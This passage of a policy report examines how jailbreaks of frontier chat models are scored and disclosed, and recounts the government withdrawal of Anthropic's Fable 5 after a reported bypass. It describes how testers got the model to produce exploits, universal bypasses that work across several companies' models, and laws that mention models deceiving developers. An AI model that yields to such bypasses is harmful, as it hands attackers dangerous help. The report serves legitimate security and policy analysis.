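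The two scales define the top score for capability gain differently. Anthropic compares the output with the work of human experts, whereas the Forum gives a 3 if the bypassed model performs about as well as it would without safeguards. If a model is only slightly better at hacking than existing tools, a bypass that removed all its safeguards could get the Forum's top score but would fall short of Anthropic's.

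Because Anthropic helped found the Forum, the similarities between the two scales are unsurprising and are not strong evidence that two groups reached the same view independently. However, Tom's Hardware found no confirmation that the company had shaped the framework.

### One finding on both scales

Suppose a tester spends an afternoon looking for a bypass and finds a prompt that gets a chat model to identify several types of flaw in web applications and write working exploits for them. The output is as good as it would be without safeguards and would save an expert weeks of work. No other available tool is nearly as useful. A beginner could use the prompt to run a largely automated attack. The tester has told only the developer.

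| Component | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4, the maximum | 3, the maximum |
| Breadth or scope | Above zero, because it works on several types of flaw | 1 or 2, because finding and exploiting flaws are related tasks |
| Ease of use | High | 3 |
| Ease of finding | Zero or the maximum, depending on how one reads the rule | 1 or 2, because it is cheap to find but not public |

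On the Forum's scale, the scores total 8 to 10 out of 12. The scope score stays below 3 because the prompt doesn't also work for an unrelated kind of attack, such as writing malware.

Discoverability is the hardest part of Anthropic's scale to score. A technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero, while one so easy to find that it might as well be public gets the maximum. This finding fits both descriptions, but the maximum makes more sense because if one tester found the prompt in an afternoon, someone else probably can too. The Forum's scale avoids most of this problem by reserving zero for techniques that take a lot of money, special access or specialised infrastructure to find.

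If someone posts the prompt on a forum the following week, the score for ease of finding rises to the maximum on both scales. If several other public models can write the same exploits a year later, the score for capability gain falls to zero on both. These scores change even though the prompt still works and the model's answers are the same as on the first day.

### When other tools catch up

Comparing a bypass with existing tools keeps developers from spending weeks on one that gives attackers nothing new, but it can also hide a problem that several developers share. If three companies' models all write the same dangerous exploit after a simple bypass, each company can score its own finding zero because the other two models also provide the exploit, so none may treat it as urgent. Developers could also publish a second score that excludes other AI models from the comparison. They should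 date each score and list the tools they compared, because a zero from 2026 may be wrong by 2028, or sooner if rivals fix their models.

A model may also still need its safeguards when a bypass scores zero. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains that developers' risk frameworks set capability thresholds and require additional safeguards for models that reach a threshold and could otherwise enable serious harm. A model can remain above such a threshold after its rivals catch up, so a bypass might score zero even though it defeats safeguards that the developer's own framework requires.

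Neither scale gives much weight to where a company uses the model. Resilient Cyber points out that the same bypass is far more serious in a model that can change a company's live systems than in one that answers customers' questions. Kumari reports a similar view from Microsoft, which wants people to judge an incident by its consequences rather than by the technique. A company that builds on a chat model therefore has to rate bypasses itself, starting from the developer's score and then accounting for what its product can access.

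Experience with ordinary software suggests that severity alone is a poor guide to which bypasses to fix first. Resilient Cyber cites research in which choosing flaws to fix by their CVSS severity score alone was no better than choosing at random, because the score doesn't show which flaws attackers are using. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped using CVSS scores to set federal agencies' repair deadlines. Developers of hosted chat models have an advantage over most software companies because they can search recent conversations to see whether anyone has used a reported technique.

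### Who gives the score

Developers usually score bypasses of their own models, and a high score is embarrassing. In August 2026, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, argued in AI Frontiers that developers have an incentive to understate severity because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. Developers also use different, mostly unpublished criteria, so one may give its top rating to a finding that another would consider minor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support Anthropic's scale as a step towards common criteria. But a published scale doesn't remove the conflict of interest if the developer decides how much capability a bypass adds.

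Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent body to maintain the scale, and suggests OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software weaknesses. OWASP is developing its own scoring system for AI flaws, which covers more than bypasses. That project's founding members include the article's author and representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so moving the scale to OWASP would reduce the developers' control without excluding them.

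A government grader would have less to lose from a high score than the developer, but outsiders may be unable to check the result. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that the White House has discussed a framework for rating models' cyber risks with OpenAI and Anthropic and does not plan to publish the details. Semafor's writer sees some value in this, since the government may want to keep what it learns about offensive capabilities private. That is a good reason to withhold particular findings, but a much weaker reason to withhold the rating criteria.

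To test how much the grader's identity matters, the developer and two outside experts could score the same 30 bypasses without seeing each other's results. If the developer's scores were consistently lower, users would know how far to adjust them. If the two experts disagreed widely, the criteria would need more work before anyone could use them to set deadlines.

### Harms other than hacking

A scale for hacking can't be reused unchanged for biological or chemical weapons. Someone can often test an exploit within minutes by running it, but checking instructions for a pathogen takes expert judgment or dangerous laboratory work. "Ease of weaponization" also has to include obtaining materials and doing the practical work, which most of the novices in the laboratory trial failed at.

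The AI security vendor 0DIN has a scale with wider coverage. Thal (2026), in *JEF Framework Expansion*, describes scoring modules for harms including illicit drugs, chemical and biological threats, genetic manipulation and copyright violations. Each module gives a fidelity score for how much prohibited content the model produced. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* combines this with how widely the technique works:

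score = 10 × (0.25 × share of vendors affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.3 × share of subjects it works on + 0.3 × average fidelity).

0DIN gives an example of a bypass that scores 6.95. It affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects and has an average fidelity of 80%. A bypass that got complete instructions for a nerve agent from one of the five vendors and two of the ten models, but worked on nothing else, would score only 3.8, because 0DIN gives a technique zero for adaptability if it can't be adapted to other subjects. The first bypass would still score 6.95 if its two subjects were drugs and copyright.

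The formula is useful for deciding how many developers to warn, since it measures how far a technique spreads. It is a poor measure of danger because it leaves out how bad the harm is and whether the attacker could get the same help elsewhere. For the most serious harms, Anthropic's order, which puts capability gain first and breadth second, is better, but biologists and chemists would have to define what counts as a gain.

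### Where a tester can report a bypass

A tester who finds a bypass needs to report the details to the right people at the developer without revealing them to attackers. Many software companies run bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write in AI Frontiers that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only developers of the most advanced models that offer concrete routes for reporting bypasses. Both run bounties for bypasses involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms. To take part, testers have to be accepted, sign a non-disclosure agreement and submit their findings for grading by criteria they can't see.

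Anthropic's agreement covers even bypasses the company has already fixed, unless it consents to disclosure. OpenAI's covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. It is unclear whether testers may warn another company if the same technique works on its model.

Anthropic's newer programme for hacking bypasses of Fable 5 has much looser conditions. Anyone can submit a finding through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Testers may tell other affected developers, and may publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. The programme doesn't pay, though Anthropic itself has warned that without legitimate channels that pay well, a malicious researcher may be tempted to sell a bypass on the black market.

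Payment also affects what testers look for. The bounty platform Intigriti argues in *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security* that rewards should depend on how harmful, repeatable and exposed the outcome is, not on how clever the bypass is. A crude prompt that reliably produces dangerous output would then earn more than an ingenious one that produces trivial output.

Testers of other models have fewer options. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude bypasses from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. SpaceXAI directs people to an email address. Barton-Cooper wrote to that address in October 2025 about a universal bypass and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He says he received only an automated reply. This is one person's account, but it resembles Mindgard's experience with OpenAI.

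Gleave's organisation tests models for developers and might benefit if they relied more on outsiders, so he isn't a neutral critic. Developers have published many of the conditions he describes, so these are easier to check than his account of their motives.

### Developers' reasons for limits

The best reason for confidentiality is that anyone can use a published bypass until the developer fixes it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, but object to confidentiality agreements that continue indefinitely after the fix. In ordinary software security, researchers have usually told the affected companies privately, kept the flaw quiet for a few months and then published it.

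That custom doesn't fully suit chat models. A software patch often removes a specific flaw, but slight variations of a blocked prompt may still work, as Mindgard found with ChatGPT's images. A published technique may also work on open-weight models, which developers can't recall once released. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore suggest a compromise in which researchers keep full prompts and harmful answers secret but can describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They would also let researchers inform governments and other affected developers.

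Google gives a different reason, saying that fixing bypasses takes long-term work across several disciplines, so a reporting programme is not the right solution. It relies on feedback tools in its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of bypasses after training on a few examples. Anthropic's quick fix for the Amazon technique supports them, though only for that technique. Even if Google is right about how long a full repair takes, an early report would help it monitor for the reported technique. The feedback tools are poorly suited to this because users can flag a bad answer but have nowhere to explain how they got it.

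Developers may also fear that a written report will help someone sue them. AI Frontiers cites legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a record of known risks could help plaintiffs prove negligence. This fear would explain why some reports go unanswered, but so would an overworked safety team. A law that required developers to acknowledge serious reports would remove the legal advantage of ignoring them.

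In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them by one standard, alert every affected developer at once and publish statistics on how quickly each fixes its models. They would pattern it on the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled software flaws in this way since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to that centre. A clearinghouse would hold a large collection of working bypasses, so it would need very good security. It would also depend on developers' cooperation. The Frontier Model Forum announced an agreement on sharing information about threats and vulnerabilities in March 2025, but the agreement is among developers and gives independent testers nowhere to send reports.

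### Legal protection for good-faith testers

A tester usually has to break a developer's rules to find a bypass, because those rules prohibit trying to get harmful answers. The developer can close the tester's account and might sue. Many software companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow certain rules. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that these promises may not cover bypasses, since companies often exclude bypasses from the programmes the promises apply to.

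In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour for AI testing, in which developers would protect good-faith researchers from both legal action and account suspension. Protection from suspension matters because a tester without an account can't continue the work, even if nobody sues. However, an attacker can claim to be a researcher to avoid suspension. Developers could reduce this risk by requiring testers to register beforehand, limit how much harmful material they collect and report findings within a fixed time.

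A developer's promise binds only that developer, so it can't protect a tester from prosecution or from another company whose model the tester also tried. Legislators could provide wider protection, but they would have to define good faith narrowly enough that someone caught seeking weapons instructions couldn't use it as a defence. Independent researchers would gain most from clear rules, because they are less likely to have lawyers or personal contacts at a developer.

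### What testers withhold

Testers who publish their results usually leave something out. The GAO omitted its prompts, and FAR.AI held back some of its attacks. The case for secrecy is strongest for universal bypasses that work on several companies' models. *From safety research prompt to cross model universal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that it took two to three hours to get such a technique working on one model, and about three days to confirm that it worked on three of four leading models without adjustment. Publishing the prompt would have let attackers use the technique without doing that work.

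Withholding a technique from the public is easier to justify than withholding it from the developer, who can't fix a weakness without knowing about it. A tester might still hesitate to report the technique if the only reporting channel requires them never to disclose it to anyone else.

Secrecy also makes false claims hard to detect. In July 2026, the hacker Pliny the Liberator claimed to have a universal bypass but kept it private. Without the method or an independent test, outsiders can't tell whether it meets FAR.AI's threshold for a universal bypass or worked on only a few impressive examples. The claim should count as unverified. Pliny's record of finding bypasses makes it plausible, but Anthropic had disputed his claim about Fable 5 a month earlier.

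Pliny could let others verify such a claim without publishing the prompt. A trusted laboratory could choose the harmful requests, watch him run the technique on a named version of the model and have experts grade the answers. It could then publish the success rate and the date, and give the method only to the affected developers. Pliny could also publish a digital fingerprint of the prompt, a short code calculated from its text that doesn't reveal the text. This would prove that he had the prompt when he published the fingerprint, but not that the prompt worked.

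## Deciding on release when bypasses are expected

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it expected people to find bypasses and had concluded that a hacker could do serious damage with the underlying model. Developers of earlier chat models could usually defend a release by arguing that even someone who got past the safeguards would not get anything very dangerous.

Anthropic began to move away from that argument in May 2025. It released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. In April 2026 it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model was so good at finding software flaws. Fable 5 belongs to the same class of models. In the month before its launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards.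 It then released the model to everyone on the claim that these safeguards would block dangerous use.

### What the case for release assumes

A developer that argues this way relies on four premises:

1. Without safeguards, the model could help people do serious harm that they could not otherwise do.
2. The safeguards will keep nearly all of those people from getting that help, because a bypass that provides it is too hard to find.
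3. If someone finds one anyway, the developer will notice and stop them before serious harm follows.
4. The remaining risk is acceptable, for instance because it is no greater than the risk from models that are already available.

All four of these premises can still be true if a bypass gets only harmless answers. A universal bypass that takes little effort makes the second premise false, and the developer then depends on the third. Noticing misuse afterwards is little help when a single answer is enough to do the harm. It works better against a hacking campaign that lasts for weeks, though the hackers in the espionage case had broken into several targets before Anthropic closed their accounts.

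Suppose 1,000 people a year try to use a model for a serious attack. If the filters stop 95% of them and monitoring stops 80% of the rest in time, 10 succeed. If somebody publishes a bypass that makes the filters useless, 200 succeed, and if monitoring fails as well, all 1,000 do. The developer therefore needs separate evidence about each layer. Public evidence about monitoring is scarce, and the GAO's test is not encouraging, since no company suspended an investigator's account until the testing was over.

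The fourth premise depends partly on what other companies offer. A developer whose model is better at hacking than any rival has to claim that its safeguards reduce the hacking help users can get to roughly what rivals already provide, because it can't claim that the model itself adds no risk. Anthropic made this claim about Fable 5, and the dispute that followed was largely about whether one bypass had disproved it.

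### The release and the order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June, after experts had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. SC Media reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested the launch version and within a few hours found a bypass for single requests about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two days, the institute could get the model to take several harmful steps in a row with software tools, but not to complete a long attack. The institute warned that it had tested too briefly for these times to measure how robust the safeguards were.

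On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 5:21 that afternoon, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or a second model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone, and Fable 5 was offline by about ten that night.

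Two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. The list included over 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable 5 stayed offline while Anthropic trained a filter to block the technique described in Amazon's report. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

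### The government's account

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the administration's first public explanation. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports Sacks's claim that a "highly credible" partner trusted by both sides had found the bypass. Sacks said officials had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix it or withdraw the model. Amodei refused, and the government then reluctantly imposed the controls.

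Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, described the decision differently when he testified to Congress in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member of Congress asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said this was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing body. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order and said no such review was required.

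Both men could be right, but their explanations imply different remedies. A new filter would fix the bypass, but it would only partly address the danger Lutnick's letter cited, that a very capable model might reach foreign military intelligence services. The government lifted the controls soon after Anthropic trained the filter, which fits Sacks's account better. But DW reports, citing a letter seen by Reuters, that Anthropic also had to promise to look for security risks and cooperate with the government.

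Several of the more serious claims come only from unnamed people. An official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, repeats the remark. We Got This Covered, also citing Politico, adds that the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one person who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to the model. Nolan notes that the basis for this suspicion was unclear, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised it with the company. If the suspicion was correct, it would be the best argument for acting within hours, so the lack of public evidence matters.

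### Amazon's account

An Amazon spokesperson told reporters that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it doesn't share details of those discussions. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the concerns himself, but Kessler would neither confirm nor deny this. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If so, Amazon was answering a request rather than trying to get a product withdrawn.

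Amazon's interests don't establish its motive. It is a major investor in Anthropic, and aicentral notes in *Investor and Informant* that it also supplies Anthropic's computing and sells competing models. Amazon stood to lose from the shutdown as an investor and perhaps to gain as a competitor. It later helped Anthropic review the report and draft a common scale for rating bypasses.

### Anthropic's account

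Anthropic said on 12 June that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. It said a demonstration it had seen found a few minor flaws that were already known. A source at the company told Axios that officials had called at 1 p.m. that day and given it 90 minutes to take the models down. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that another person close to the company claimed the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

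By 30 June, Anthropic had compared Fable 5 with other models. It reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same flaws. All eight models it tested on the one exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce it. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had only gotten the model to do routine defensive work.

The company wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. But it argued that withdrawing a model over a narrow bypass would halt nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone.

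### What outsiders can check

Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and advises the Commerce Department on technology controls. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used software with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. They got the model's help by presenting the work as ordinary defence. She considered this help exactly what defenders need from a model. Dozens of security experts joined her in an open letter against the controls.

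Moussouris's description supports Anthropic's account of how serious the researchers' findings were, although "already known" isn't quite accurate for flaws planted in new code. Her description is also hard to reconcile with public reports, summarised in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), that the bypass gave access to unrestricted abilities such as finding previously unknown flaws. She also predicted that nobody could block the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. Anthropic's new filter blocked the reported technique but caused more false alarms, so she was right about the drawback.

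The comparison with other models shows that the answers in Amazon's report were not dangerous, but the same technique might have produced worse answers on harder targets. A tester could check this by choosing software in which Mythos 5 finds serious flaws and weaker models find none, then trying the technique on the original version of Fable 5 with that software. If Fable 5 found those flaws too, officials had good reason to worry. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it has not published a test of this kind. On the public evidence, the UK institute's bypass looks more serious than Amazon's, but it did not lead to an order.

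Much of the other evidence is also unpublished, including Amazon's report and any assessment by CAISI or the NSA. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that Anthropic's old and new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", but CAISI's view is known only from Anthropic's post. The order became public because Bloomberg published it on 16 June. When the government let Mythos 5 return, Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted it was still unclear how Anthropic had addressed the original concerns.

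The order's legality is also unsettled. Commerce had long advised companies that using software over the internet without receiving its code was not an export, and Mayer Brown cites three such opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the rule Commerce relied on concerns military intelligence users in certain countries, whereas the order covered foreign nationals from every country. A legal technology company sued on 23 June, but *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that the company dropped its claims a week after the controls ended, so the case produced no ruling.

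### Withdrawing the model or grading the bypass first

One policy is to withdraw a model after any credible bypass and investigate afterwards. This is sensible while it is unclear whether the bypass is severe, because a short withdrawal can be reversed and a serious attack may not be. But credible bypasses are common. If testers found one every month and each took 18 days to resolve, as Fable 5's did, the model would be offline about 60% of the time.

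The administration's position was narrower. Sacks said Anthropic could have fixed the bypass instead of withdrawing the model, and an unnamed official told Axios that only models at or above Mythos's level raised the concern. Anthropic's warning that the same standard would halt all new releases is therefore overstated as a reply to the government, at least until most new models reach that level. Its underlying objection still holds for models at or above it, since nobody expects them to be free of narrow bypasses.

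Automatic withdrawal also gives great power to anyone who reports a bypass, and that person may be a competitor. It also makes developers more reluctant to share their own findings, as Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned after the order. Legitimate users lose access too. A British member of parliament complained that hospitals and researchers had been using Fable 5, though they can't have come to depend on it much in three days.

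The alternative is to act strongly only on severe bypasses. Anthropic proposes to start countermeasures as soon as it confirms one of the most severe kind, such as a bypass that attackers are using to disable power grids, and to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. This avoids needless shutdowns but requires somebody to judge severity quickly and credibly. In June the developer and the government reached opposite conclusions about the same finding within a day.

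*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes a standing process for making that judgment. CAISI and the NSA would meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders currently have the advantage. The two agencies would also receive reports of new bypasses, reproduce each one along with its variants, and test it on models from other companies. They would then rate it and share the result within the government.

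CNAS would rate a bypass by how many kinds of request it works on, how dangerous the resulting help is, and how many people can obtain or reproduce the bypass. It would also consider depth, meaning whether the bypass works for one reply, a whole conversation or a long task that the model carries out with tools. Depth is a useful addition to the developers' scales because it distinguishes a model that describes an attack from one that carries it out. In depth, the UK institute's bypass of Fable 5 had gone beyond a single reply but stopped short of a complete attack.

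The government would match its response to the rating. It could ask for a fix for one bypass technique or for the whole system of safeguards, allow access only to people with verified identities, or cut off public access. It could also help protect the systems that attackers would probably target.

This process would have addressed the main factual dispute in June, because government testers would have checked for themselves whether other models gave the same help. Officials would then have had less reason to rely on either company's account. But CNAS doesn't say which rating should lead to which response, how long the agencies may take, or whether a developer can appeal. An agency could follow the whole procedure and still withdraw a model over a minor finding. Agencies could make that harder by publishing a summary of each assessment, without publishing the technique.

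### Limiting access to vetted users

A developer can avoid part of the problem by giving its most dangerous features only to people it has checked. In September 2026, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest level in its risk framework. It planned to give the full hacking abilities only to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Anthropic makes a similar division between Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

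Even if a developer vets who can use its restricted model, the public version still needs safeguards if it has the same underlying abilities. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, so somebody with a good enough bypass of Fable 5 could get much of what Anthropic reserves for its partners. To avoid this, a developer would have to give the public a model that lacks those abilities, and ordinary programmers would lose some useful help.

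Restricted access can also fail. Bloomberg reported that unauthorised users got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. They could do whatever the restricted version allowed without a bypass.

A limited release also requires someone to choose the users. Under the letter of 26 June, Anthropic could provide Mythos 5 only to organisations on the government's list, and Lutnick reserved the right to change that list at any time. The same day, another developer released new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request. According to Mayer Brown, the developer called this a short-term step towards wider release. A list can be drawn up quickly, but it favours large organisations that officials already know over those such as a small hospital's security team, which may need the same help but have nobody to ask for it.

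### Defences outside the model

Moussouris would rather fix the software than tighten the filters. A flaw remains in a program whether or not a chat model will point it out, and defenders who get the best models can repair it before attackers find it. A repaired program is safe from that flaw no matter which model the attacker uses. Biology has partial equivalents to such repairs, such as companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA.

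A model can find software flaws much faster than people can confirm them, write repairs and install them. Patrick Garrity, a security researcher, estimated in September 2026 that software makers had fixed less than 1% of the flaws Mythos had found. Defences outside the model can therefore reduce the damage from a bypass in the long run, but they can't justify weak safeguards at release.

Users can strip open-weight models of their safeguards, so the second and third premises of the release argument fail together. A developer can still defend an open release by showing that the stripped model adds little to what people can already do, or that other defences would contain the harm. But the developer must be right the first time, because no order can recall copies people have already downloaded. The day after the Fable 5 order, Moonshot released a coding version of Kimi K2.7 for anyone to download,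 according to aicentral.

Moussouris predicted in June that many foreign and open models would match Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within months. If she is right, safeguards on the leading closed models mainly delay attackers' access to these abilities. A few months in which only defenders have a new ability may still be long enough to repair the most important systems. The delay is much less useful if the developer also keeps the model from most defenders, so broad vetted access and strict public filters work better together than either does alone.

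### What the law requires

No US federal law sets a standard for how well a model must resist bypasses. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 directs agencies to create a voluntary system in which developers give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. According to S&P Global, Kessler said companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take part. A person familiar with the Fable 5 dispute told Axios the result was "a de-facto licensing regime". Developers can't prepare well for such a regime because the government hasn't published what it would count as an unacceptable bypass.

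The European Union comes closest to an explicit requirement. Article 55 of its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The accompanying voluntary code of practice is more specific. Developers who sign it promise safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and the code gives jailbreaking and retraining attacks as examples of such pressure. They also promise to release a model only if they judge its serious risks acceptable, and to restrict or recall it if necessary. Neither text sets a maximum success rate for attacks, so the developer is the first to judge whether its safeguards are sufficient.

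California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including how they decide whether their safeguards are adequate before release, and they must follow what they publish. They may not make materially false statements about these risks, so a developer that exaggerated its resistance to bypasses could break the law. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. These incidents mainly involve actual harm, stolen weights, or models that escape control or deceive their developers. A bypass like Amazon's, which was found by researchers and hurt nobody, would not normally qualify.

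New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also relies on published safety plans and incident reports, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.
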